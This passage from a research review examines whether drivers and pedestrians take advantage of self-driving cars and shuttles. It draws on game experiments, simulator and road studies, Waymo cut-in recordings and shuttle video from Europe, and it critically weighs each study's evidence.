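If people behave on roads as they did in the games, the researchers expect driverless taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York. Which city adopts them first would be a poor test of their explanation, because regulation and street layout also affect where such taxis can succeed.

### When software takes away the risk of a crash

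People can also become less considerate towards each other when software prevents crashes. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove toy-sized robot cars over the internet, watching through an onboard camera. Pairs of players drove towards each other on a single-lane road for ten rounds. Players earned more for arriving sooner, up to $1.50 a round. Leaving the road to let the other car past cut a player's speed by 75 per cent, and players who collided earned nothing for that round.

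Some pairs of players drove without assistance. In other pairs, both cars had auto-braking, which stopped them once before a collision, or auto-steering, which swerved them off the road at the last moment. Without assistance, one player gave way to the other in 34.6 per cent of rounds. Auto-braking raised this to 48.6 per cent, and auto-steering cut it to 4.7 per cent.

The payoffs explain much of the drop. Let $b$ be the reward for an unobstructed drive, $c$ the cost of swerving by hand and $c^*$ the cost of an automatic swerve. A player who swerves gets $b - c$. A player who goes straight gets $b$ if the other swerves, but if both go straight, they crash and get 0. Auto-steering replaces that 0 with $b - c^*$. When $c^*$ is no larger than $c$, going straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other player does. After an automatic stop, by contrast, one of the players still has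 to leave the road, and the slower approach gives them time to work out which one.

Some pairs could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Among pairs without assistance, this raised the share of rounds in which players took turns giving way from 5.3 to 24.7 per cent. With auto-steering, nobody took turns, with or without messages. Among pairs who could send messages, those with auto-steering still earned more than those without assistance, about 65 cents a round compared with 56.

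Another 15 pairs began with auto-steering and lost it after five rounds, but they did not start giving way significantly more often. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect outlasts the technology. Five more rounds from 15 pairs is limited evidence for that, and turn-taking might have returned in a longer game.

Every player in this experiment faced another person, so it can't measure how people treat machines. But it does offer another explanation for why drivers cut in front of self-driving cars. They may care less about a machine, or they may be sure that there won't be a crash. In the second case, they might do the same to a human driver who was just as reliable.

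### From two dollars to a road

Games like these can isolate the effect of believing that the other player is a machine. Karpus and colleagues changed only that belief and kept the payoffs and the partner's rate of cooperation the same. On a street, a self-driving car also looks different, brakes differently and may be more reliable, so it is hard to tell which difference a driver is responding to.

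The effects are probably a different size on real roads, because players lost so little when they crashed in the laboratory game of chicken. When a crash could injure someone, people's weaker consideration for machines can affect their behavior only once they are confident that the car will stop. Also, no player had the right of way in these games, so going first broke no rule.

A game played only once is realistic in one respect, because drivers seldom meet the same stranger twice. But the cars in a self-driving fleet can all run the same software, so what a driver learns from one applies to the next. That makes many brief encounters more like a repeated game against a single opponent. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier research in which algorithms could win people's cooperation in repeated games, but only while people thought they were playing with another human.

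*Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes real merging as a continuous negotiation. A driver can therefore test a self-driving car by edging forward, which is much less risky than committing to a single choice in a game.

Playing on a screen may itself make people less considerate. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared physical robot cars with virtual ones in a similar experiment with 240 people. Players had fewer conflicts and reciprocated more when the cars were physical, although auto-steering outweighed this benefit. Their partners were always people, so it is unclear whether players would also be more considerate toward a machine if its car were physical.

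In most of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, no person lost money when someone exploited the AI agent, but a self-driving car may have passengers. The comparison of Japan and the United States cites research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its earnings determined another person's pay. Drivers might therefore be more considerate towards a self-driving taxi carrying a passenger than towards an empty one.

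## Do drivers take smaller gaps in front of self-driving cars?

If drivers care less about machines than about people, or are surer that a machine will brake, they should accept smaller gaps in front of self-driving cars. Researchers have looked for this effect in simulators, on a quiet Dutch road and in recordings of American traffic. Most of the differences they found were small, and in some experiments they found none. The clearest difference was among drivers who were in a hurry and had just heard that self-driving cars avoid collisions.

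### Merging against the clock

Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, put 17 people in a driving simulator and had them stop at a series of stop signs. Traffic went by at 50 km/h with only one gap wide enough to enter, and anyone who took it would force the next car to brake. That car was self-driving at five of the ten junctions and had a human driver at the other five. The experimenters told participants that the self-driving cars were programmed to drive defensively to avoid collisions, but every car in the traffic behaved the same way.

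Participants drove the course once at leisure and once with a cash reward for finishing within a time limit. Under the time limit, they took the gap in front of self-driving cars 89.0 per cent of the time and in front of human drivers 69.4 per cent of the time. Without the limit, they took it 27.1 per cent of the time in front of self-driving cars and 34.1 per cent in front of human drivers, so drivers who weren't in a hurry were, if anything, slightly more careful around the self-driving cars.

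This comes close to the definition of exploitation, because participants pulled out in front of a car that had the right of way and made it brake. Both kinds of car behaved identically, so the 20-point difference under time pressure must come from what participants believed about them. The effect of the time limit makes sense, because someone who loses almost nothing by waiting gains little from a car that is sure to yield. But 17 people made all 168 decisions under the time limit, and the test behind the reported p-value of 0.002 appears to treat every decision as independent. A few bold drivers could account for much of the difference.

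The same group's next experiment did not reproduce this result. In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 12 drivers who each turned left across oncoming traffic at 100 simulated junctions. The drivers were again offered a bonus for speed and told that the self-driving cars were programmed to drive defensively. The gap they accepted half the time was 3.09 seconds in front of self-driving cars and 3.08 seconds in front of human drivers. Even so, seven of the 12 said they had preferred to turn in front of the self-driving cars.

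Acceptance did rise more sharply with gap size for self-driving cars, going from 5 to 95 per cent over 0.65 seconds, compared with 4.17 seconds for human drivers. Unni and colleagues suggest that participants felt more certain about the self-driving cars. Taken literally, the fitted curves mean that drivers would take a 3.5-second gap 98 per cent of the time in front of a self-driving car and 64 per cent of the time in front of a human driver. They would hardly ever take a 2.5-second gap in front of a self-driving car, but would take it 31 per cent of the time in front of a human driver. If drivers were exploiting the self-driving cars' caution, they should have taken more of the short gaps as well.

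The curve for self-driving cars is uncertain, though. Only 15 per cent of the traffic was self-driving, and the experiment included no gaps between 3 and 3.5 seconds, where most of the steep rise would have to be.

Participants also wore caps that measured blood oxygen in the brain with infrared light. A statistical model used four seconds of these recordings to identify which kind of car a driver was about to turn in front of. It was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. The recordings differed most in brain areas that other research has linked to weighing up actions. However, the self-driving cars were also the only yellow ones and had nobody at the wheel, so some of the difference may reflect what drivers saw rather than how they valued the turn.

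### A junction in Greenwich

TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017) describes a larger simulator study for GATEway, a British project to prepare for self-driving vehicles in London. Sixty drivers who were in no hurry waited at a give-way line while 20 cars passed at 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. Either 20 or 80 per cent of the cars were self-driving, recognisable by a roof-mounted lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

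Drivers accepted an average gap of 4.62 seconds when a fifth of the cars were self-driving and 4.42 seconds when four-fifths were, which is 1.8 metres less at 20 mph. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but TRL tested many outcomes in this study, and one result at that level could easily be due to chance.

The size of the gap drivers took did not depend on which kind of car they cut off. This is weak evidence that they treated both kinds alike, because each test compared about ten drivers who had cut off one kind with more than forty who had cut off the other. Drivers also did not single out self-driving cars. When self-driving cars made up 20 per cent of the traffic, they were 18 per cent of the cars that drivers pulled out in front of, and when they made up 80 per cent, they were 82 per cent, as would be expected if drivers chose gaps without paying attention to the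 car behind.

In a second task, drivers came up behind a slow vehicle on a dual carriageway and could either pull out ahead of a car approaching in the next lane or let it pass. They pulled out in 9 of 120 drives when the approaching car had a human driver, in 15 of 120 when it was self-driving with a discreet sensor, and in 21 of 120 when the sensor was obvious. This trend is consistent with drivers exploiting self-driving cars, but TRL judged the numbers too small to test. Four drivers made 19 of the 45 manoeuvres, and only one of them reported treating the two kinds of car differently. That driver thought that the self-driving cars dropped back when someone pulled out, but both kinds did.

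The participants described themselves as mostly patient and careful drivers, and TRL concluded that people generally knew too little about self-driving cars to treat them differently. The result therefore matches the half of the experiment by Trende and colleagues in which participants were not in a hurry. The study can't show what the same 60 people would have done if they had been late for work.

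### A Prius with a fake sensor

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, studied this question on a real road, a straight three-kilometre stretch near Rozenburg in the Netherlands with about 30 vehicles an hour. The same professional driver drove the same Toyota Prius in every run. In some runs, the car had a fake lidar on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see.

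Eighteen men took part in their own cars. Each waited in a parking area with a hand raised as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered it at the last moment when he would have been willing to merge in front. These self-reported critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius appeared to be self-driving. For safety, nobody pulled out, so the experiment measured what drivers indicated they would do, which takes less nerve than driving into the gap.

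Before their last three runs with the "self-driving" Prius, about half of the men read that it avoided risks and could predict what other road users would do. Their average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. The others read that it could not always detect its surroundings, and their average fell only slightly, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. Participants said they felt safe because a person in the Prius could take over. The two groups' averages were already about two seconds apart before they read anything, a larger difference than either description made, which shows how much individual drivers differ.

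Participants also overtook the Prius. Those who had read the favourable description cut back in 1.3 seconds ahead of it on average, compared with 1.7 seconds in the runs before anyone had read a description. But when they drove behind the Prius, they kept about the same distance whether or not it appeared to be self-driving.

Soni and colleagues point out that when a driver merges or cuts back in, the car behind has to keep the two apart, whereas a driver who follows has to keep the distance himself or herself. The contrast between merging and following is some of the better evidence that people count on a self-driving car to brake, because a general feeling of ease around such cars should have shortened following distances too. The evidence is weaker because the following distances came from satellite positioning with an error of four metres per sensor, and because the Prius held a steady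 speed that gave participants little reason to vary theirs.

### When the traffic itself is different

In all of these experiments, the supposedly self-driving cars drove like the others, so any difference had to come from what people believed. *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022) also varied how the cars drove. In a Swedish simulator, 18 people drove on a three-lane motorway where the surrounding cars were either all human-driven or all self-driving. The self-driving cars changed lanes less and kept to steadier, generally lower speeds.

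When participants joined from a ramp, their average time gap to the car ahead was 2.3 seconds in human-driven traffic and 1.3 seconds in self-driving traffic. When they started on the main road, the average gap was 3.0 seconds in human-driven traffic and 3.5 seconds in self-driving traffic. Almost every participant drove differently in the two kinds of traffic, but some followed more closely in self-driving traffic and others left more space.

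Aramrattana and colleagues suggest that the time gap dropped from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds because the self-driving cars had bunched in the lane next to the ramp, where they moved slowly and steadily, and left participants little choice but to squeeze in between them. If so, the drop isn't evidence that participants were exploiting the cars. The time gap also measures the distance to the car in front of the participant, so it can't show how much room the participant left for the car behind.

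Soni and colleagues summarise a similar result from a Dutch simulator study by Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021). Drivers at on-ramps accepted gaps up to 12.7 per cent shorter when self-driving cars had the far-left lane to themselves than when those cars mixed with other traffic or were absent. Since Dutch ramps normally join from the right, these drivers were probably merging in front of human-driven cars. Self-driving cars can therefore change the gaps people accept by changing where other traffic drives, even if nobody is taking advantage of the self-driving cars.

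### Cut-ins recorded by Waymo's cars

Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis in several American cities, has published a large set of recordings from its cars' sensors. They show the path of the Waymo car and of every vehicle it detected nearby. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, May 2026) uses 25,906 of these recordings, each about nine seconds long, to compare how closely drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars and in front of human-driven ones.

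Their software searched for cars that changed lanes and ended up no more than 25 metres ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 cases where the vehicle behind was the Waymo car and 3,172 where it was a human-driven one within 75 metres of the Waymo car. The "gap" here is the distance from the rear bumper of the car cutting in to the front bumper of the car behind, at the moment of entry. Because this is only the space left behind the car cutting in, it is much smaller than the gaps of several seconds that drivers look for at a junction.

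| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the car behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.90 km/h | 3.83 km/h |
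| Median speed lost by the car behind in the next 2 s | 2.42 km/h | 1.42 km/h |

The typical driver left two metres less in front of the Waymo car. With this many cut-ins, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap sizes in the two groups overlap heavily. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the one ahead of the Waymo car would have the smaller gap about 57 times in 100.

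Speed could have caused this difference, because the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car happened in faster traffic. Alhuraish and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cut-ins where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, which left 291 ahead of the Waymo car and 1,007 ahead of human drivers. The difference shrank only slightly, to 1.74 metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in an eighth of a second.

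The difference looks larger when measured as the share of gaps below 10 metres, which was 68.0 per cent ahead of the Waymo car and 51.8 per cent ahead of human drivers. But gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous, were less common ahead of the Waymo car. If drivers were pushing in wherever they expected the car to yield, there should have been more of these too. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car brakes so reliably that very small gaps don't last. But the gaps were measured at the moment of entry, so this explanation makes sense only if the car had already begun to slow when it detected the other driver drifting over.

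### Pulling away from the Waymo car

In Alhuraish and colleagues' figures, the typical driver who cut in front of the Waymo car was going 6.9 km/h (1.9 metres per second) faster than it, so the gap between them was growing. This contradicts their claim that drivers approach the Waymo car at a higher closing speed, which they take as a sign that those drivers expect it to make room.

The time-to-collision results agree with this. Time to collision can be calculated only when a gap is closing, which happened in just 61 of the 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car. In the other 91.4 per cent, the gap was steady or growing. The paper states in one passage that the Waymo car was travelling at least as fast as the other car in those cases, which contradicts its own speed measurements.

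Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car typically left a gap about two metres smaller than drivers who cut in front of a person, but they also pulled away about 0.85 metres per second faster. If the cars held their speeds, the two-metre difference would be gone in a little over two seconds. This is a rough calculation, since the median gap and the median speed difference may not come from the same cut-ins.

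The Waymo car hardly had to brake for the typical cut-in, either. It lost 2.42 km/h in two seconds, an average deceleration of 0.34 m/s², compared with 0.20 m/s² for human drivers. The Waymo car's rate is half of what is expected under the National Academies guidelines when someone turns in front of traffic. These figures are medians, so they don't show how many drivers, if any, forced the car to brake hard.

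The paper describes one cut-in that looks much worse. The driver entered 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo car and then braked, and the gap shrank to 5 metres. Time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds, short enough to count as a serious conflict by the early Swedish standard. The Waymo car was already closing at 3 metres per second when the other car came in, which puts the case among the unusual 8.6 per cent, although Alhuraish and colleagues call it representative and its gap matches the median.

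Some of the measurements also need checking. For lane changes in front of the Waymo car, the median gap at entry is 7.58 metres, but the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres. By the paper's definitions, the smallest distance can't be larger than the distance at entry. Perhaps one was measured between bumpers and the other between the centres of the cars. The two groups differ by only 1.1 metres in smallest distance.

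The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds in both groups, just above the software's 0.5-second minimum, but the example in the paper took 2.5 seconds. The software may have detected only the end of many manoeuvres, or counted some movements that weren't deliberate cut-ins.

### How much room there was to begin with

A larger problem is that the Waymo car leaves more room ahead of it than human drivers do, as Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge. This could make accepted gaps smaller even if drivers treat every car alike.

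Drivers could leave smaller gaps in front of a Waymo car than in front of people even if they follow the same rule for both. Suppose that they enter any space of at least 20 metres between two cars and always move into the middle of it. Suppose also that human drivers leave 12 metres half the time and 30 metres the other half, while the Waymo car always leaves 22. Ahead of people, drivers will enter only the 30-metre spaces, and a car 5 metres long will have 12.5 metres behind it. Ahead of the Waymo car, they will enter the 22-metre spaces, and the same car will have 8.5 metres behind it.

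To rule this out, researchers would need to know which gaps drivers rejected, but the Waymo analysis includes only the gaps they accepted. A consistent following distance might also explain why fewer of the gaps ahead of the Waymo car were very small or large. All of these cars ran one company's software, while the human drivers in the comparison group ranged from tailgaters to people who leave a lot of space.

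Alhuraish and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because both kinds of cut-in come from the same recordings. But the same recording can include a fast lane and a slow queue, and the cars cutting in ahead of the Waymo car were typically 37 per cent faster than those cutting in ahead of other cars. Matching on the speed of the car behind removes part of this difference, but it doesn't account for traffic density, which lane each car was in, or whether a driver had to change lanes to reach an exit. The researchers recommend that self-driving cars leave at least two metres more as a precaution. That would give the cars longer to react, but also give the next driver a larger space to move into.

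Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared Waymo's recordings with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix, filmed in January 2023. They found that Waymo's data had too little sharp braking and too few short headways (the time between one car passing a point and the next car passing it). One likely reason is that Waymo's software later smooths each vehicle's path, using both earlier and later frames, which can erase sudden movements. But the helicopter study was small, with 13 lane changes and 38 stops behind another vehicle, and the two datasets also differ in place and date. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim to know how much of the mismatch comes from smoothing.

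Smoothing alone wouldn't make gaps ahead of the Waymo car look smaller than other gaps, but it could affect the two groups unequally. Every car that cut in ahead of the Waymo car was close to its sensors, while many of the others were farther away or partly blocked from view.

The recordings also date from before 2021, when most people had had little chance to learn how self-driving cars behave, and Waymo's driving has changed since. A nine-second clip doesn't show whether the driver had met such a car before. If the two-metre difference reflects beliefs about self-driving cars, many of those beliefs probably came from the cars' general reputation, much as they did for the simulator participants who had read a briefing.

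### Following a self-driving car

Following distances can show whether people find self-driving cars easier to predict when there is no priority to gain, but they can't show whether people exploit the cars. A person who follows a self-driving car more closely hasn't taken its turn, and is the one who has to brake if anything goes wrong.

Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, studied how people drive behind an automated Chevy Bolt at Texas A&M University. According to the summary by Soni and colleagues, the nine drivers kept shorter headways and drove more smoothly behind the Bolt than behind a human driver. Wen and colleagues (2022) also found shorter headways behind self-driving cars in Waymo's recordings, along with steadier driving and longer times to collision. Drivers who follow closely but smoothly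 are probably responding to a car that is easy to follow rather than being reckless.

Researchers can disagree about what these data show, because an early search of Waymo's recordings found only 274 cases of a person following a self-driving car. Recordings from self-driving cars run by the ride-hailing company Lyft contain far more such cases. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* uses the Lyft recordings and older recordings of ordinary traffic, and reports that headways were shorter and less varied behind self-driving cars.

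Shorter headways don't necessarily mean that drivers' attitudes have changed. *Beyond behavioural change*, another analysis of the Lyft recordings, tests three alternative explanations and finds that all contribute. It also stresses how much steady, uniform driving matters. The same difficulty arises with the cut-ins, where other drivers may treat a self-driving car differently because it drives differently.

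Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior following an autonomous vehicle*, separated the effect of a self-driving car's appearance from the effect of how it drives. When their ten drivers could recognise the self-driving car, some followed it more closely, some stayed further back and some made no distinction. When they couldn't recognise it, they followed it just as they followed a human driver. In this experiment, drivers responded to the car's appearance and their trust in it, not to how it drove. The average response could therefore vary widely depending on how many participants trusted the car, which may be one reason small studies of self-driving cars disagree so often.

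People may also copy the traffic around them. Aramrattana and colleagues describe a simulator study by Gouy and colleagues (2014) in which people drove beside a line of self-driving cars that were not yielding to them. Participants followed the car in front of them more closely when the self-driving cars were 0.3 seconds apart than when they were 1.4 seconds apart.

### Taking advantage or judging the risk better

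Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps ahead of the Waymo car. Drivers may deliberately take space that they would not take from an attentive person, or they may have learned that the car brakes smoothly and now consider smaller gaps safe. They consider the distinction unimportant to engineers, who have to plan for the smaller gaps either way. But if the car stopped yielding, a driver who relies on it to brake might stop cutting in, while one who finds its steady speed easy to judge might carry on.

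The typical recorded cut-in is easier to explain by better judgement than by exploitation. The driver was going faster than the Waymo car, left it a modest but growing gap, and made it slow down very little. Exploitation is more plausible in the simulator merge under time pressure, where participants had no right of way and the car behind had to brake. The Dutch results also fit exploitation, since drivers were bolder only where the Prius would have had to keep the cars apart.

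But the "self-driving" cars in both German simulator experiments drove exactly like the others, so participants were not judging the risk better. They relied on the briefing, even though those in the second experiment had 100 junctions at which to notice this. A driver who trusts a sticker or a roof sensor in the same way could badly misjudge a car that brakes late or fails to detect them.

Drivers may take smaller gaps in front of self-driving cars to get away from an unfamiliar vehicle, as well as because they are confident it will stop. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, ran a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, classed as aggressive, moderate or defensive. The aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to behave aggressively towards self-driving cars than towards human drivers, but they also felt more anxious and less comfortable around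 the self-driving cars.

A few drivers describe their motives openly. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a TikTok video in which Riley Rojas says that when she meets a Waymo car at a stop sign, "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first." She is certain that the car will stop. She is exploiting the car's predictable yielding, but one video can't show how common this is. Other people in the article complain that Waymo cars have become more aggressive and now run stop signs, which, if true, makes Rojas's habit riskier than she thinks.

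## Do pedestrians step out in front of cars they expect to stop?

In surveys about imagined risky crossings, people say they would be somewhat more willing to cross if the car were self-driving. The difference often disappears, and sometimes reverses, when people have to judge an approaching car. Street cameras in three European cities recorded few people taking advantage of driverless shuttles.

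### What people say they would do

Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, surveyed 493 people in Australia online about crossing in risky situations. In some scenarios, respondents were more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. According to the summary in *Wait or cross?*, they also trusted the self-driving cars more and saw less risk in crossing in front of them. But respondents didn't have to judge a car's speed or distance, and few of them had probably encountered a self-driving car.

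Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk perception and trust in autonomous vehicles on pedestrian crossing*, surveyed 589 people in China using a simulated video. People were more willing to cross in front of self-driving cars if they trusted them, and less willing if they perceived more risk. Because this correlation compares trusting people with wary ones, it can't show whether anyone is bolder in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one.

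*Wait or cross?*, the study of automated truck platoons, came closer to a real decision. Its 603 participants watched a virtual-reality video from the kerb of a single-lane road as nine trucks passed at 20 km/h. The gaps between trucks grew from 2 seconds to 9, and participants pressed a button when they would cross. The scene had no crosswalk because Chinese law would have required the trucks to yield at one.

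On average, participants accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, or about 30 metres. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds, so most would have cleared the road without a truck having to brake. Only 0.82 per cent, about five people, took the 2-second gap, which was too short to cross at that pace.

Trust made little difference to the gap. In the study's statistical model, people whose trust in automated trucks was one standard deviation higher perceived 0.17 standard deviations less risk, and each standard deviation of perceived risk went with a gap 0.49 standard deviations longer. Multiplied together, these figures mean that one standard deviation more trust reduced the gap by just 0.08 standard deviations. Trust had no significant effect beyond this. A habit of breaking traffic rules had about twice as large an effect. Participants rated the risk after choosing a gap,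 so some may have played down the risk to match what they had just done.

Survey answers can also be a poor guide to who will take risks. *Wait or cross?* summarises two American studies led by Deb. In a 2017 survey of 482 people, those who admitted to breaking traffic rules felt more confident about crossing in front of self-driving cars. But in a 2018 virtual-reality experiment with 30 people, deliberate rule-breakers were more cautious than others.

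### Judging an approaching car

Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, tested whether a car's appearance affects when people decide to cross. They showed 61 young adults videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a road with no crosswalk. The car either kept going or braked gently and stopped four metres away. Some videos showed a human driver, while others showed an empty driver's seat, sometimes with a text label identifying the car as self-driving, and sometimes with a roof sensor as well.

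The car's movement largely determined when participants decided to cross. The label and the sensor had no significant effect on their decisions, although participants spent longer looking at them. But they decided earlier when a display on the front of the car showed a pedestrian symbol as the car braked.

Earlier comparisons summarised in *Wait or cross?* disagree about whether automation matters:

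| Study | Participants and method | Response to self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018) | 24, real car made to look self-driving | No significant difference in critical gap or stress |
| Dey and colleagues (2019) | 50, videos of a car with a hidden driver | No significant difference in willingness to cross |
| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) | 55, virtual reality | Less willing to cross if they recognised the car as self-driving |
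| Rad and colleagues (2020) | 60, simulation | More willing to cross |
| Dommes and colleagues (2021) | 60, virtual reality | Started later and took longer to cross |
| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2021) | 20, virtual reality | Less likely to cross if they thought the car was self-driving |

These experiments are small, and one with 24 people could easily find no significant difference even if there were a modest effect. Still, if a general belief that self-driving cars always stop were enough to make pedestrians bold, more of the experiments should have shown that effect.

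Dommes and colleagues did find that participants crossed more boldly in one situation, accepting shorter gaps when a self-driving car gave way in the near lane while a human-driven car approached in the far lane. This is dangerous because the human-driven car could still hit them.

Pedestrians also take cues from each other. In an experiment by Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, 15 people in Spain and 15 in Australia physically walked onto a virtual crosswalk. Each stood with their back to the road and turned round when a self-driving car was 30 metres away. The car braked in one of three ways:

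- **Moderate:** it approached at 18 km/h and stopped before the crosswalk, braking at 1.8 m/s².
- **Emergency:** it approached at 30 km/h and stopped at the same place, braking at 5 m/s².
- **Not yielding:** it approached at 30 km/h but braked at only 1.8 m/s², so it stopped beyond the crosswalk. It would still have been doing about 24 km/h where the other two had stopped.

Participants stepped out earliest, with the car furthest away, when it approached slowly and braked moderately. They stepped out latest when it didn't yield. Simulated pedestrians standing nearby either waited for the car to stop or set off before it had begun to brake. When the simulated pedestrians set off early, the Spanish participants tended to go earlier too, even in front of the car that didn't yield. The Australians went earlier only when the car braked moderately.

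The result for the car that didn't yield is less certain, because the runs that combined it with daring companions always came last, when participants may have been more used to the task. But if people do follow each other off the kerb, one person who knows that a car will stop could lead several others to cross without knowing it.

### What these experiments teach their participants

An experiment can test whether people learn to exploit a self-driving car only if it lets them discover that the car yields more reliably than a human driver. Lyu and colleagues showed each video five times, but every version of the car, including the one with a human driver, stopped in half of its videos. Participants who paid attention would have learned that a self-driving car was no more likely to stop than a human-driven one.

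Martín Serrano and colleagues used practice runs to show participants that the car might not yield, which would discourage anyone who had arrived expecting it to stop. The trucks in *Wait or cross?* never slowed. These experiments therefore measure people's existing beliefs and how well they read a car's movement. They can't show what someone would do after repeatedly seeing the same kind of car stop.

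### Shuttles in France and Greece

In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) analysed about 23 hours of video from driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The shuttles averaged 7 to 14 km/h. Trained coders classified 516 encounters in which a pedestrian, cyclist or driver came within about five metres in front of a shuttle or changed their behaviour because of it.

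Someone "tested" the shuttle in only five of these encounters. Two men jumped out in front of it to see if it would stop, a teenage girl stuck out her leg, and two teenage boys ran back and forth ahead of it. In the fifth case, a man seemed to be communicating with the operator on board. In another 37 encounters, people stopped to let the shuttle pass. In Trikala, they did this unusually often at zebra crossings, where pedestrians should have had priority.

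Camara and Fox cite this study to support their warning that pedestrians may come to push in front of a car that always yields. Five tests in 516 encounters are weak support for that. The number of tests also isn't a good measure of exploitation, because people who jump in front of a shuttle out of curiosity don't save any time. Someone who calmly walks out and makes the shuttle brake when it has priority is exploiting it more clearly, but the coders would have counted that person among the 186 who crossed in front of the shuttle, along with everyone who crossed normally.

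The coders also identified 14 near misses. In 13 of them, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, the early Swedish threshold for a serious conflict. Few of the near misses look like exploitation. Five happened at pedestrian crossings in Trikala, and in others people had their backs to the shuttle and moved away when they noticed it.

Madigan and colleagues point out that many of the people in the videos would have met the shuttles only once or twice. The team also had no footage of human-driven vehicles on the same routes, so they can't say whether people would have been more careful around an ordinary minibus.

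### A summer in Oslo

In *Interact or counteract?* (2022), De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues looked for changes over time by filming two automated shuttles at five places along a 1.2-kilometre route in Oslo. They filmed between May and November 2019, starting on the day the service opened. The shuttles travelled at up to 18 km/h, with a steward on board who could take over.

Coders marked every case where a pedestrian, cyclist or e-scooter rider behaved ignorantly or aggressively towards a shuttle. This included stepping out when the shuttle was already very close and possibly had the right of way, which is closer to exploitation than testing is. They found 21 cases among several thousand encounters, too few to show whether such behaviour became more common. Other kinds of encounter showed little consistent change. When a pedestrian and a shuttle met head-on in the shared areas, the pedestrian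 moved aside more than 90 per cent of the time.

De Ceunynck and colleagues suggest that people didn't learn to take advantage of the shuttles because the shuttles didn't reliably yield. At one site, the shuttles failed to give way in 20 of 78 encounters (26 per cent) with people at pedestrian crossings, compared with 31 per cent for human drivers. At another site, both failed to give way half the time. Pedestrians who watched the shuttles would have had little reason to think they were more likely to yield than other traffic.

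This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Failing to give way to someone waiting at the kerb is different from failing to stop for someone in the road, and the shuttles were programmed to brake whenever anything came too close. People could have learned to step out and rely on the shuttles to brake. One cyclist apparently learned to rely on this braking, as the operator reported that the cyclist rode close to the shuttle almost every day for a while, forcing it to stop. The 21 cases don't include this because the cameras weren't recording at the time.

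In a related interview study, some cyclists said they had begun to show the Oslo shuttles less consideration, which gives some support for learning among cyclists. Pedestrians in Oslo reported no such change, and neither did cyclists or pedestrians in Kongsberg, another Norwegian city with automated shuttles.

### Why pedestrians may hold back

Novelty can make people both cautious and curious. Someone who has never seen a driverless shuttle doesn't know how soon it will brake, so it makes sense to leave more room. The same uncertainty makes a few people jump out in front of it to see what happens. Both reactions should fade as the vehicle becomes familiar, so a trial in which most people encounter it only once or twice provides little evidence of how they will eventually behave.

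Speed affects how much a pedestrian can gain by stepping out instead of waiting. An Oslo shuttle was 4.75 metres long and took less than two seconds to pass at 10 km/h, so letting a nearby one go by meant only a short wait. At that speed, anyone who stepped out more than about 4.2 metres ahead could also get clear without it braking. A self-driving car at 50 km/h is a harder test of whether pedestrians rely on a car to stop, because they depend on its brakes from much further away.

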